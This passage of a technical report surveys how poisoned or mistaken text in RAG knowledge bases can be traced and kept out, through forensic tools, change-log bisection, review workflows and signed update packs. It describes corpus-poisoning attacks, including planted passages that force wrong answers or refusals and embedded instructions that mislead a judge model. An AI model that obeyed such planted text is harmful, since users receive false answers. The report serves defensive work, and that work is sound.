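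| Model version and settings | Ruling out a change of model |
| Answer | Checking whether the error comes back |

Logging beyond the top-k would have helped with the reorganised handbook. The exception for contractors ranked sixth, so a log of the five retrieved chunks would not include it.

An investigator can start by sending the saved prompt to the same model ten times. If the wrong answer appears once, ordinary variation in the model's output may explain it, but if it appears nine times, the cause is probably in the prompt, and it makes sense to look there for the text responsible.

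### Removing suspects until the results are clean

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built RAGForensics for this purpose. It needs only the question and the wrong answer, and works as follows:

1. It retrieves the top five chunks for the question.
2. It gives a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, the question, the wrong answer and one chunk at a time. The judge decides whether the chunk encourages that answer, and its instructions are to ignore whether the answer is true.
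3. It removes the chunks that the judge flags and searches again, so that lower-ranked chunks move up.
4. It stops when the judge has cleared five chunks, which then form the new top five.

Repeating the search matters because an attacker may have planted more texts than fit in the first results. With five planted texts per question, the judge has to read at least ten chunks.

The researchers ran three attacks on three datasets and collected 50 successful wrong answers for each combination. The ranges below cover the three attacks.

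| Result | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted texts found | 99.6–100% | 96.8–98.8% | 99.2–100% |
| Honest texts flagged | 0.4–1.6% | 1.6–2.4% | 1.2–2.7% |
| Attacker's answer after removal | 0% | 6–12% | 0% |
| Correct answer after removal | 52–56% | 40–54% | 80–84% |

The last row shows that removing the false text often doesn't bring back the right answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried adding a short, correct text for each reported question, marking it as the latest information, and telling the model to prefer text with that mark. This raised correct answers to 96–100%, but someone has to know the right answer first. The added text would also keep overriding other pages after the rule changes, so an operator who uses this repair should log it and set a review date.

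Much the same team later found a serious weakness in RAGForensics. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, tested it on four attacks that make the assistant refuse to answer. RAGForensics missed 61–80% of the planted texts on Natural Questions and 54–87% on HotpotQA. Across five datasets, 55–97% of these attacks still worked after it removed everything it flagged. The researchers say that instructions inside the planted texts misled the judge model.

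Their replacement, RAGOrigin, relies less on one model's judgment. It works down the ranking in batches of five chunks and has the assistant answer from each batch, stopping once half of the batches no longer produce the wrong answer. It then scores each chunk it has covered on its similarity to the question, how well a small model can predict the question from it, and how likely that model is to give the wrong answer after reading it. It sorts the chunks into two groups by average score and flags the higher-scoring group.

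RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of legitimate texts and missed at most 1% of planted ones on those five datasets. Each investigation took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees. But dividing scores into two groups always produces a higher-scoring group, even if no chunk was planted. An operator therefore needs separate evidence that a document caused the error before acting on the result.

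### Finding the words responsible

Removing a whole chunk because of one false figure also removes everything else in it. RAGCharacter looks for the characters responsible by hiding parts of the saved prompt and rerunning the model. It first hides the wrong answer's words in the highest-ranked chunk that contains them. If the model still gives the wrong answer, it hides up to five whole chunks, one at a time, and picks the one whose absence weakens the error most. Within that chunk it tests up to five sentences, then up to 12 shorter passages, and then shortens the best passage in at most six steps. It can repeat the process three times if several passages support the error.

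The method requires no access to the model's internals, only a few dozen extra questions per round in the worst case. Cui and Liu tested it on two datasets with five attacks and six models. They used F1 to measure the overlap between the characters it marked and those the attacker had planted. Average scores for each attack were 0.86–0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69–0.96 on MS MARCO. In a comparison on four of the models, a version of RAGForensics that also picks out a phrase scored 0.36–0.72 on Natural Questions and 0.28–0.66 on MS MARCO.

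Those scores are weaker evidence about the hiding-and-asking procedure than they appear. RAGCharacter finds one passage by matching the wrong answer's text and another by hiding words. Cui and Liu scored the first, and counted only cases in which the answer matched a planted claim. They acknowledge that the method may favour attacks that state the false answer explicitly. With GPT-4o-mini on MS MARCO, only 32–40% of responses matched a planted claim, while another 25–41% gave answers that matched none.

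Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, use the model's gradients instead. A gradient measures how much a small change in an input would change an output. For each token x in a retrieved document, their program, TRACE, calculates

influence(x) = ‖∇ₓ log P(y | document)‖

Here y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:", and P is the probability that the model writes it next. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It keeps phrases that recur in several documents, then repeats the calculation with each phrase in place of y. If the same words are influential again in enough documents, it raises an alarm.

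TRACE doesn't need a reported error and can run before the model answers. But it needs the model's weights to calculate gradients, so an operator who rents a closed model can't use it. *AttnTrace* (2025) has a similar restriction because it uses the model's attention weights, which describe how strongly each token draws on the others.

| Method | Starting point | Access to the model | Output | Reported cost |
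|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | Question and wrong answer | Questions only | Suspect chunks | 5–17 seconds with small models |
| RAGOrigin | Question and wrong answer | Questions only, plus a separate small model | Suspect chunks | About 2 seconds on eight GPUs |
| RAGCharacter | Saved prompt and wrong answer | Questions only | Suspect characters | Up to a few dozen extra questions per round |
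| TRACE | Retrieved documents | Gradients | Alarm and likely false answer | 1–9 seconds |

The times for RAGForensics and TRACE come from Chen and colleagues, who ran both with the same three small models. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95–100% of attacks, compared with 85–99% for RAGForensics. At a more balanced setting, it detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of searches that weren't under attack. If 10 of 10,000 questions were under attack, TRACE would raise about nine true alarms and 1,300 false ones at that setting. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE only for initial screening.

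TRACE is also poorly suited to detecting edits. In all those tests, the five retrieved documents were all planted. When only one was planted and the other four were genuine, TRACE caught 10% of attacks in its balanced setting. Retrieving 20 documents instead of five raised the false-alarm rate to 85%, because words had more chances to recur. The false-alarm rate was 39% on 17 questions for which at least three genuine documents supported the right answer. TRACE would usually miss a changed figure on a single page, and it could raise a false alarm when several pages repeat a correct rule.

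### Halving the change log

An operator who keeps snapshots can search the list of changes instead of the text. Suppose a question had one stable answer on 1 March and a different one on 31 March, and the log lists 4,096 changes in between. The operator asks the question on the corpus as it stood after change 2,048. If the new answer appears, the cause is in the first half of the list, and if the old answer appears, it is in the second half. Each test halves the number of remaining changes, so the search takes 12 rounds, since 4,096 is 2¹².

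Programmers find faulty code changes the same way. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) describes a more general method, delta debugging, which reduces to this simple search when each change depends on all the earlier ones. The 12 rounds for a RAG corpus are a calculation that no published experiment appears to have tested. The operator must also be able to query any past state easily, for example with a store like Prajapati's.

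The saved rankings can shorten the search for the change behind a wrong answer. In an exact embedding search with unchanged settings, a change can affect the results only by altering, adding or deleting a chunk in the old or new top-k. If k is five, the operator has at most ten chunks to look up. If the system also uses keyword scores, importing documents on another subject can reorder the results, so it is safer to search the full list of changes.

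Random answers cause more trouble. If each test points the right way 95% of the time, the chance that all 12 do is 0.95¹², or 54%. The operator can repeat each test and follow the majority:

| Answers per round | Total answers | Chance of finding the right change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 54% |
| 3 | 36 | 92% |
| 5 | 60 | 99% |

These figures assume that errors are independent. Majority votes also fail if a change makes the wrong answer more common but still a minority. If its frequency rises from 10% to 30%, most answers are right both before and after, so the vote doesn't detect the change. The operator has to compare frequencies instead, which takes many more answers. *Git Bayesect* (hauntsaninja, 2026) presents a tool for this kind of problem in software, such as a machine-learning test whose pass rate falls from 95% to 75%.

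*Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method, developed at Google for software tests that sometimes fail at random. The method gives every change a probability of being the cause and updates the probabilities after each test. It runs the next test near the point where the running total of the probabilities reaches one half. In a study of more than 13,000 test failures, this was more accurate than ordinary halving, for which extra repeats eventually stopped improving accuracy. The operator of a RAG system could start with higher probabilities for changes to retrieved chunks. But Google's formulas treat a passed test as proof that the code was still sound, whereas a RAG system can give the right answer by chance even after a harmful change, so the formulas would need error rates for both false passes and false failures.

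Halving can also mislead when changes interact. Suppose the exception for contractors ranks third, and three imports about home offices each push it down one place. It leaves the top five after the third import, so halving identifies only that one, although undoing any of the three would bring the exception back. The handbook's new pages may also do no harm until a cleanup run deletes the old page, and halving would identify the cleanup. If an answer flips, flips back and flips again, halving finds one of the flips, which may not be the one that matters.

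Delta debugging handles combinations better because it tests subsets of the changes. It returns a set in which every change is necessary for the failure, so it would return all three imports. In the worst case it needs n² + 3n tests, or nearly 16.8 million for 4,096 changes, but in practice it can need far fewer. Cleve and Zeller needed 470 tests to isolate one faulty change among 8,721 in a debugging program, and 97 after grouping the changes by file, directory and function. An operator could similarly group corpus changes by document.

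*Provenance Guided Rollback Suggestions* (2025) is the closest test on data rather than code. It looked for the updates behind faulty results in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from a database. Delta debugging took 370 to 6,135 seconds when it finished, and one run exceeded two hours. A method that used records of how each result was derived was more than 26 times faster on average. A RAG system has no such exact record, because its log doesn't show which sentence led the model to its answer.

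### Honest mistakes and missing passages

RAGForensics, RAGOrigin and RAGCharacter should also be able to find a clerk's typing error, as long as the page containing it was in the prompt. Neither the RAGForensics judge nor the method of hiding words relies on the error being deliberate. But the experiments on all three used wrong answers caused by attacks, so their accuracy on ordinary mistakes is unknown.

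Zhang and colleagues propose a way to recognise complaints not caused by poisoning. After RAGForensics removes its suspects, the operator asks the question again and, if the wrong answer persists, concludes that no attack caused it. This would catch an error that the model learned in training, but it would give the wrong result for the reorganised handbook. When a contractor reports the answer "up to three days a week", the judge would flag the page containing the correct rule, because that page encourages the answer. Removing the page would probably change the answer, so the test would point to an attack. If the operator then deleted the page, employees would lose the right answer too.

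RAGCharacter would make a similar mistake because it searches only the saved prompt. Hiding "three days" would suppress the contractor's wrong answer, but the cause was a sentence missing from the prompt. Cui and Liu acknowledge that their results don't cover a repeated search or changed chunk boundaries. *TracLLM* (2025) extends tracing to prompts with 50 retrieved texts. The exception is more likely to be present in a prompt that large, but TracLLM still can't identify a text that is absent.

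Research on diagnosing ordinary RAG errors does consider missing text. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* separates three causes: the search missed the right document, the evidence didn't reach the final prompt, or the model had the evidence and still answered wrongly. *RAGExplorer* (2026) automates a similar series of checks. One of its thresholds is 70% rather than 100% because systems can often answer correctly from partial evidence. That is reasonable for general questions but risky for rules with exceptions, where the missing part may be the one that applies to the user.

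These diagnoses require someone to know which chunks contain the right answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) finds them for one dataset by showing GPT-4o-mini the question, the correct answer and all the chunks of the source document. It asks ten times and keeps the chunks that the model chooses more than eight times. An operator could do this for a complaint, but only after finding the right document, and the search itself may not find it. Joshi and colleagues analysed 20,146 relevant documents that their auditing method had missed, and 98.6% had never come up in its searches, although nearly all of these were from one medical collection.

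Snapshots offer a way around this that none of these studies tested. The operator repeats the question on an older snapshot that gave the right answer and lists the chunks that were in the prompt then but aren't now. The operator then adds each chunk back to the current prompt separately and asks again, which takes at most k tests, not counting repeats. For the handbook, restoring the old "Remote work" chunk would bring back the complete answer. Comparing that chunk sentence by sentence with the current prompt would show that only the exception is missing, and a text search would find it in the document on contractors, under "Site access".

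## Approving changes before they reach the index

Tracing starts only after someone has received a wrong answer. An operator can instead hold back each change until a program has tested it and a person has approved it, as software teams do with new code. This works only if reviewers can see how a change affects the answers, have time to consider it, and can't be bypassed.

### From proposal to release

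The table follows the staff handbook's split through such a workflow.

| Step | What happens | Effect in the handbook example |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The author submits all related edits together | Reviewers see the deletion of the old page alongside the new documents |
| Classify | A program labels each edit as an addition, rewording, deletion or move, and lists the saved questions it could affect | Sentence hashes show that every sentence survived; questions that used to retrieve the old page go on the list |
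| Test | The pipeline builds a candidate snapshot, and the assistant answers the listed questions twice on it and twice on the live one | The exception for contractors disappears from the answer to "How many days a week can I work from home?" |
| Review | A reviewer reads the diff next to the old and new answers | The diff looks harmless, but the answers show the loss |
| Approve again | For a risky change, a second person responsible for the subject must agree | Whoever manages contractors is more likely to notice than another handbook editor |
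| Release | All searches switch to the new snapshot at once | Nobody gets an answer from a half-split handbook |
| Keep a way back | The operator saves the old snapshot and practises restoring it | If a contractor complains later, the complete answer can return without a new build |

Only the comparison of answers reveals the problem, because the label "move, no rewording" would reassure a reviewer who saw just the diff. The saved questions must include the general one that doesn't mention contractors, since a question that does would probably get the right answer from both snapshots. The author can then fix the problem by repeating the exception in the document on working arrangements.

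The pipeline has to remove orphaned chunks before the test. Otherwise the old "Remote work" chunk would hide the loss until the next cleanup, after everyone has approved the split.

Approval should apply to an exact snapshot, identified by its root hash. If the author edits a page after approval, the hash no longer matches and the release program can refuse the snapshot. Restoring an old snapshot also undoes every later correction, so the operator has to either reapply those corrections or reverse only the faulty change, and then rerun the saved questions.

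### Signed knowledge packs

An insider who can write directly to the index can skip all these steps. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe a stricter system, in which a device accepts new text only as a signed knowledge pack. They designed it for small computers without a network connection, but a company could apply the same checks to updates for any index.

A pack contains chunks of text, sometimes with their embeddings, and a manifest that lists every addition, replacement and deletion. Anyone who holds a content key can add chunks, but replacing or deleting existing text requires signatures from a set number of editors. If two of three editors must sign, an attacker who steals one editor's key still can't change the remote-work rule.

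Before installing a pack, the device checks that:

1. The signatures and hashes match, and nobody has revoked the keys.
2. The pack has a higher sequence number than the installed version and follows directly from it.
3. The changes in the pack are the ones that the manifest declares.
4. Enough editors have signed the replacements and deletions.
5. The pack fits the history in a public log, so a publisher can't quietly give different devices conflicting histories.

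The sequence number stops an attacker from resending last year's signed tax pack. It also means that if version 41 turns out to be faulty, the device will refuse version 40, so the publisher has to reissue the old text as version 42. Restoring old text also requires editors' signatures, so a company would need enough editors on call.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested 19 update cases on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer. Twelve were structural attacks, which break the rules about keys, versions or declared changes. The other seven were three legitimate updates, three attacks through the content, and one pack whose embeddings didn't match its text. The device rejected all 12 structural attacks and made the expected decision in 17 of the 19 cases.

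The contradiction screen, which quarantines additions that score 50% or more, caused both misses, one on a harmless addition and one on a poisoned one. The 12 rejections show that the program enforces its rules against the attacks its developers chose, but not how often it would stop other people's attacks.

The poisoned addition also shows a gap in how the keys are divided. Someone with only a content key can't edit the page on working arrangements, but can add a page saying that contractors may work from home. The assistant may then retrieve the new page ahead of the old one. An operator could close part of this gap by requiring editors' signatures for any addition that changes the answer to a saved question.

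### Old packs, revoked keys and signed falsehoods

*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026), an earlier study on the same type of computer, compared two sets of checks on eleven packs. The basic set covered signatures and hashes. The layered set also covered the sequence number, expiry date, revoked keys and embedding model.

| Pack | Basic checks | Layered checks |
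|---|---|---|
| Valid newer version | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older version | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired | Accepted | Rejected |
| Built for another embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key, but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
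| One passage altered after signing | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Valid signature, false content | Accepted | Accepted |

The basic checks let through six of the nine attacks on the update procedure, and the layered checks stopped all nine. Checking the valid pack took about 4.5 milliseconds with either set of checks, compared with 29 minutes to embed its 950 passages on the device.

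The first version of the layered program had a serious flaw. It accepted a signature made with any key in its store, then checked whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked. An attacker with a revoked key could sign a pack, name the current key, and pass both checks. The earlier tests would not have caught this flaw, which the researchers found during a review. They fixed it by requiring the named key to match the signature, added the case to their tests, and reran them all.

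They also list conditions they didn't test. An attacker must not be able to reset the stored sequence number or send a false list of revoked keys, and the device must install the same bytes it checked. The expiry check needs a correct clock. Without one, sequence numbers still keep out old packs, but the device can't tell that someone is withholding newer ones.

The case in the last row of the table had the worst consequences. The researchers picked 30 questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had answered correctly. For each question, they wrote five passages that repeated the question and stated a wrong answer, then signed the enlarged pack with the publisher's valid key. The false passages filled an average of 2.9 of the three places in the prompt. Correct answers fell from 30 to zero. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave some other answer to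 one.

Checks on the answers barely helped. One made the assistant decline when the best passage wasn't similar enough to the question, but the planted passages repeated the question and scored well above the minimum. Two others tested whether the retrieved text supported the answer. Since the false passages did support it, these checks blocked only one of the 14 planted answers.

The attack added 150 passages that followed a template to the existing 950. The researchers acknowledge that an attentive editor might well have noticed them, but nobody reviewed the pack before signing it. Because the experiment tested signing without review, it can't show how often a reviewer would have caught the false text.

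### How much people have to review

Suppose an update contains 10,000 changed chunks, two of them malicious, and a screening program flags 95% of malicious chunks and 1% of harmless ones:

harmless chunks flagged = 9,998 × 0.01 ≈ 100

malicious chunks flagged = 2 × 0.95 = 1.9

Reviewers would see about 100 harmless changes for two malicious ones. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about eight and a half hours. There is a 90% chance (0.95²) that both malicious chunks reach a reviewer. If reviewers recognise 60% of the malicious chunks they see, they will stop 1.14 of the two on average.

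These assumptions are generous, since no published test has measured a screen on a realistic mix of honest and malicious edits. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, reviewers would spend 83 hours checking 1,000 harmless chunks. A stricter setting that caught 80% of malicious chunks and flagged 0.1% of harmless ones would give reviewers only about 10 harmless chunks to check, but the chance of flagging both malicious ones would drop to 64%. Some of the chunks counted as harmless will contain honest mistakes, which are also worth finding.

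The operator can shorten the list before anyone reads it. If half of the 10,000 chunks changed only because their boundaries moved, removing them from the list cuts the false alarms to about 50. The program should still test the answers that depend on the removed chunks, because moved text caused the problem in the handbook. Grouping the remaining chunks by document also lets a reviewer judge related edits together.

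### Matching the review to the risk

A company can save its most careful review for changes that could do the most harm. Both the source of the text and the consequences of an error matter, as in this example policy.

| Source | An error would cause little harm | An error could affect pay, safety or legal rights |
|---|---|---|
| Known editor | Release after automatic tests; read a sample later | One reviewer, who also sees the changed answers |
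| Regular import from an approved source | Release after automatic tests | One reviewer, who checks the original source |
| New source or unknown author | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
| Any source, if the edit deletes or moves a rule or exception | One reviewer | Two reviewers |

If 1% of 10,000 changes need two reviewers at five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 17 hours. Reviewing all 10,000 this way would take 1,667 hours.

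An edit's size shouldn't decide its tier, and trust in its source can also mislead. A malicious insider starts out as a known editor, so even editors with good records should have their changes to the most consequential pages reviewed. If the program puts every reorganisation in the lowest tier because the wording stayed the same, it will release the split handbook after a test that may not include a question that would reveal the problem.

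Review also delays corrections. If 50 people a day ask about a travel allowance and the page gives the wrong amount, holding the correction for three days produces 150 more wrong answers. For urgent cases, one person could release the correction and a second could check it the next day. An attacker would mark a false edit as urgent too, so this route should require an outside source for the new amount and alert the page's owner.

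Another option is to withdraw the page until someone has checked it. Removing the whole page is safer than removing only the disputed sentence, because that sentence may be an exception to a rule that would still look complete without it. The operator should then ask the question again to check that the assistant declines to answer and doesn't use an old copy from somewhere else.

### Evidence from Wikipedia

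The best measurements of human review come from Wikipedia. Some of its language editions use Flagged Revisions, a system that by default hides edits by new or unregistered users from most readers until a trusted volunteer approves them. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) compares 17 editions in the year before and the year after they introduced the system.

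The researchers counted publicly visible edits that another editor later reversed. The monthly number dropped immediately by 1.27 standard deviations overall, and by 1.78 for unregistered users. The share of all edits that were reversed showed no clear change, so the system hid bad edits without improving what people submitted. Unregistered users seemed to contribute less, but that result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

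This measure doesn't count vandalism that nobody noticed. If a reviewer approved a plausible false date and nobody reversed it, the edit counted as good. The drop therefore shows that review keeps out bad edits that volunteers recognise, but not how often it catches subtle errors.

The wait for approval depended heavily on the number of reviewers. According to Tran and colleagues, German Wikipedia had 19,994 reviewers and a median delay of two hours for edits by unregistered users, while Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 reviewers and a median delay of more than 13 days. The editions also differ in other ways, such as how many edits they receive, so reviewer numbers may not explain the entire gap.

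In *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation*, Tran, Take and colleagues (2024) gathered waiting times for pages with pending edits in 11 editions. The table shows the times for five of them.

| Edition | Median wait | 5% had waited longer than |
|---|---|---|
| German | 2 hours | 1 day |
| Polish | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Hungarian | 4 hours | 5 days |
| Russian | 14 days | 31 days |
| Ukrainian | 27 days | 170 days |

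The figures come from Wikipedia's own statistics pages and include at least one error. For Esperanto, the 35th-percentile wait is longer than the median, which is impossible. However, the waits in Russian and Ukrainian are too long to be explained by a similar error, and interviewees also described backlogs that volunteers couldn't clear.

One pending edit can hold up others. If a trusted editor corrects a page that already has an unreviewed edit, most readers still see the older approved version. A company's approval program should therefore let an urgent fix go ahead separately. It should also not queue the whole existing corpus for review on its first day. When Wikipedia editions switched the system on, it also sent older edits for review, and reversals jumped that month.

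Tran and colleagues also analysed 67 documents and interviewed seven people, and found that reviewers disagreed about what their job was. Some thought they should stop only obvious vandalism, and others wanted to check facts. One editor asked whether a reviewer has to find the printed magazine cited for a damaging claim about someone. Another described volunteers who watch hundreds or thousands of pages and check them only superficially. A company can avoid some of these problems by telling each reviewer which source to consult and what approval means.

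Wikipedia's volunteers also tried tiered review. English Wikipedia decided that reviewing every page was too much work, so it used review for pages that people seldom edit but often vandalise. Some editors objected that a page then gets protection only after repeated attacks. German Wikipedia automatically trusts registered editors after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments. A patient attacker could reach that threshold.

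Wikipedia's volunteers use ORES, a program that estimates how likely an edit is to be damaging. *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020) reports that the site's quality controls can remove bad edits within seconds or minutes, but some interviewees feared that such quick reversals would discourage well-meaning contributors. One suggested that a syntax error could stay for half an hour or even a day. Staff at a company may likewise stop updating the handbook if a program automatically rejects their corrections.

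The lessons about queues, unclear instructions and overworked reviewers probably apply to companies too. The evidence on harmful edits is less relevant, because Wikipedia's system mainly holds back strangers and newcomers, many of whom make obvious changes, while an insider at a company has a valid account and knows what looks normal. Wikipedia's readers can also see and correct the page, whereas an employee using an assistant sees only its answer. But a company can send a change to the person who set the policy, who will often know whether the change is right.

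### What official guidance recommends

Two widely used sources of security advice recommend parts of this workflow. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, recommends detailed access controls, checks on knowledge sources and regular audits of the knowledge base. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in three other countries, recommends checking data before it enters a system, having whoever revises data sign the revision, and recording every change in an append-only ledger.

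Both cite evidence, but mostly about the threats. The reference list in a Japanese translation of OWASP's *LLM08:2025* includes research on information leaking from embeddings and on conflicts between sources. The 2026 edition of OWASP's wider list of risks draws on broader evidence. OWASP (2026) describes it as grounded in thousands of real incidents, and Cyber Security News reports that OWASP's team collected 7,714, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incidents counted for about 25% of the ranking and votes by practitioners for about 75%. This evidence helps justify keeping data poisoning and embedding weaknesses on the list, where SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* confirms they remain, but it doesn't measure how much harm an audit or an access rule prevents.

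The NSA document, which is mainly about training data, cites research on attacks against large public datasets. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, so attackers can edit pages just before one is taken. The research estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The document therefore recommends taking snapshots at random times or freezing edits long enough for review. A company that imports Wikipedia pages could similarly wait a few days before using a new revision.

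The remedy follows logically from the attack, but the document does not measure how many malicious edits the remedy would stop. It acknowledges that the method depends on curators being able to recognise such edits, and that subtle ones can look valid to human reviewers. RAND also recommends checking documents with hashes and signatures, but cites mainly company web pages to support this.

The size and speed of a change to a document collection don't reliably show whether it is an attack. A well-meaning colleague can split the handbook and change dozens of answers overnight, while an attacker needs to change only one digit in a tax deduction. The NSA suggests that gradual changes in data are more likely to be ordinary drift and that abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. That may be reasonable for the data flowing into a trained model, but it would mislead the operator of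 a RAG system.

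## Running systems and reported incidents

Most of the experiments so far used test collections in which researchers had already marked the right documents for each question. A company with a hundred million passages has no such labels, so it can't count the documents its search misses. Joshi and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase designed Re:CAP to look for missing documents without labels and tried it on two live systems. The other evidence about running systems comes from product documentation, support forums and security researchers.

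### Auditing two live systems

Re:CAP works through a sample of questions as follows:

1. The assistant answers the question as usual, and a language model lists the topics covered by the answer and the retrieved documents.
2. The model writes five further questions about related topics that aren't on the list.
3. The assistant's own search retrieves up to 50 documents for each of these.
4. A judge model reads every new document. If the document covers a topic that isn't on the list, the program adds the topic and counts it as a gap.
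5. The program runs up to three rounds, and normally stops early if a round finds nothing new.

With the reorganised handbook, the assistant's answer would cover the three-day allowance but no exceptions. A follow-up question such as "Who has to work on site?" could then retrieve the page on contractors. Joshi and colleagues tested a similar case on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several documents. They removed relevant passages from the initial results but left them in the collection, and the audit found at least 98% of them again.

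Re:CAP can't find an exception that someone has deleted from the index. It also discards documents that contradict the assistant's answer. If an insider changed "three days" to "two days" on the main page, the audit might find an old welcome letter with the original figure and discard it.

The table shows the results from the live systems.

| | AI Search | NEWS QA |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Research, news and regulatory filings | News from several suppliers |
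| Passages | About 123 million | About 70 million |
| Questions audited | 200 | 200 |
| Documents in the initial results | 10 | 47 on average |
| Share of topics found only by the extra searches | 77% | 78% |
| Sampled documents that added information | 75.6% of 90 | 72.2% of 90 |
| Median cost per question | $1.68 | $1.79 |
| Average cost per question | $2.73 | $2.03 |

A high share of new topics doesn't mean the original answers were bad. One live question was just "idr news", a request for news about the Indonesian rupiah. The assistant summarised central bank policy and market forecasts, and the audit then added five topics, including the effect of a weak rupiah on property developers' debts. A property analyst would want to know about that, but someone checking the currency's outlook might not.

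Three JPMorgan employees who hadn't written the paper read 180 of the extra documents that the judge model had classified as filling a gap. By majority vote, they found that 73.9% of the documents added relevant information missing from the original answer (95% confidence interval 67–80%). Because the sample contained no documents that the judge model had rejected, it can't show how many of those were useful, or how often the readers would have said yes to any document on the subject.

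On the public datasets, an audit cost $0.59 to $2.05 per question on average. The live averages were at or above the top of that range, partly because some users asked for long briefings, and the most expensive question cost $24.86. Running the same 200 questions before and after an index update would cost roughly $800 to $1,100 at the live averages. On HotpotQA, using smaller models cut the cost of the audit by a factor of 4.6 and reduced the share of relevant documents found by about half a percentage point.

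### When a change in the scores comes from retrieval

An operator who compares two audits needs to know how much the scores vary by chance. Joshi and colleagues ran the audit three times on the same 100 MuSiQue questions without changing the documents or the search.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found (recall) | 89.7% | 0.4 points |
| Gaps per question | 3.77 | 0.19 |
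| Gap rate (share of topics that count as gaps) | 83.2% | 1.2 points |

They argue that a shift well beyond this range must come from retrieval, as long as the operator has kept the questions, settings and exact versions of all models the same. "Retrieval" here covers a rebuilt index, a new embedding model and a change to the documents. Replacing the judge model can shift all the scores, so the operator then has to rerun the "before" audit with the new judge.

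The argument is harder to apply to a live system because recall, the steadiest score, requires a list of relevant documents, and neither live system has one. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating a drop of five percentage points in recall as a real decline. To use that rule, an operator would first have to label the relevant documents for a sample of questions.

Counting gaps requires no labels, but the count isn't very sensitive. Joshi and colleagues advise treating any change smaller than about two standard deviations, or 0.38 gaps per question, as unresolved. When they switched from keyword search to a combination of keyword and embedding search on MuSiQue, recall rose by about six points, but the average number of gaps fell by only 0.28, too little to distinguish from noise under their rule.

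The gap rate averaged 99.1% on AI Search, so it could hardly rise if the search got worse. This average also conflicts with the rate's definition. The rate was exactly 100% for 189 of the 200 questions, which would mean that the initial answers to those questions contributed no topics. The program stops at 50 topics per question, so the other 11 questions could have had at most 550 topics in total, but 1,101 topics came from initial answers. The share of topics found only by the extra searches, 77%, is the safer figure.

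Joshi and colleagues audited each live system only once, so it is unknown how much the results vary by chance. The variation may well be larger for long briefing requests than for MuSiQue's short factual questions. An operator could measure it by repeating the audit on an unchanged index, which would cost another few hundred dollars each time.

Even a real shift in the scores doesn't show whether the change to the collection that caused it was harmful. Importing 50 good reports on one subject can create more gaps, because they won't all fit in the initial results. Deleting a page can reduce the number of gaps because the audit can no longer find that page, so a careless or malicious deletion could look like an improvement.

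### How products handle edits and deletions

Whether an edit or deletion reaches the index depends on the product and its settings. Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage*, from the documentation for Azure in China, says that Azure AI Search detects edits from file timestamps but detects deletions only if the operator sets up a policy for them. According to AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*, Bedrock processes both edits and deletions, but only when a person or program starts a sync. With LangChain and LlamaIndex, the developer decides whether to carry edits and deletions over to the index.

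| Product and setting | After an edit | After a deletion at the source | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Search with Azure Storage, no deletion policy | Updates the text at the next run | Keeps the old text | What it indexed and when |
| Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases | Replaces the text at the next sync | Removes the text at the next sync | List of syncs, with counts and warnings |
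| LangChain, default | Adds the new text and keeps the old | Keeps the old text | Hash, time of writing and source |
| LangChain, "incremental" or "scoped_full" | Replaces the text | Keeps the old text | Same |
| LangChain, "full" | Replaces the text | Removes the text | Same |
| LlamaIndex, default | Adds the new text without checking for the old | Keeps the old text | None |
| LlamaIndex with a document store, default | Replaces the text | Keeps the old text | Document identifier and latest hash |
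| LlamaIndex with a document store, "upserts_and_delete" | Replaces the text | Removes the text | Same |

These descriptions are evidence of how the designers meant each product to work, but not of how reliably it works. They also apply only if documents keep their identifiers. None of the records in the last column includes the old wording or the name of the person who changed it.

Like LangChain's full cleanup, LlamaIndex's "upserts_and_delete" removes every document that a run didn't load, so it is just as dangerous when the run is incomplete. Glean divides the work similarly, passing on deletions in its full crawls but not in its incremental runs.

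LlamaIndex checks for earlier versions of a document only when a document store is attached, which a developer can easily miss. LlamaIndex's *Ingestion Pipeline* explains this requirement, but the simplest example on the same page has no document store. With a document store but no vector store, the program prints a warning and skips only exact duplicates.

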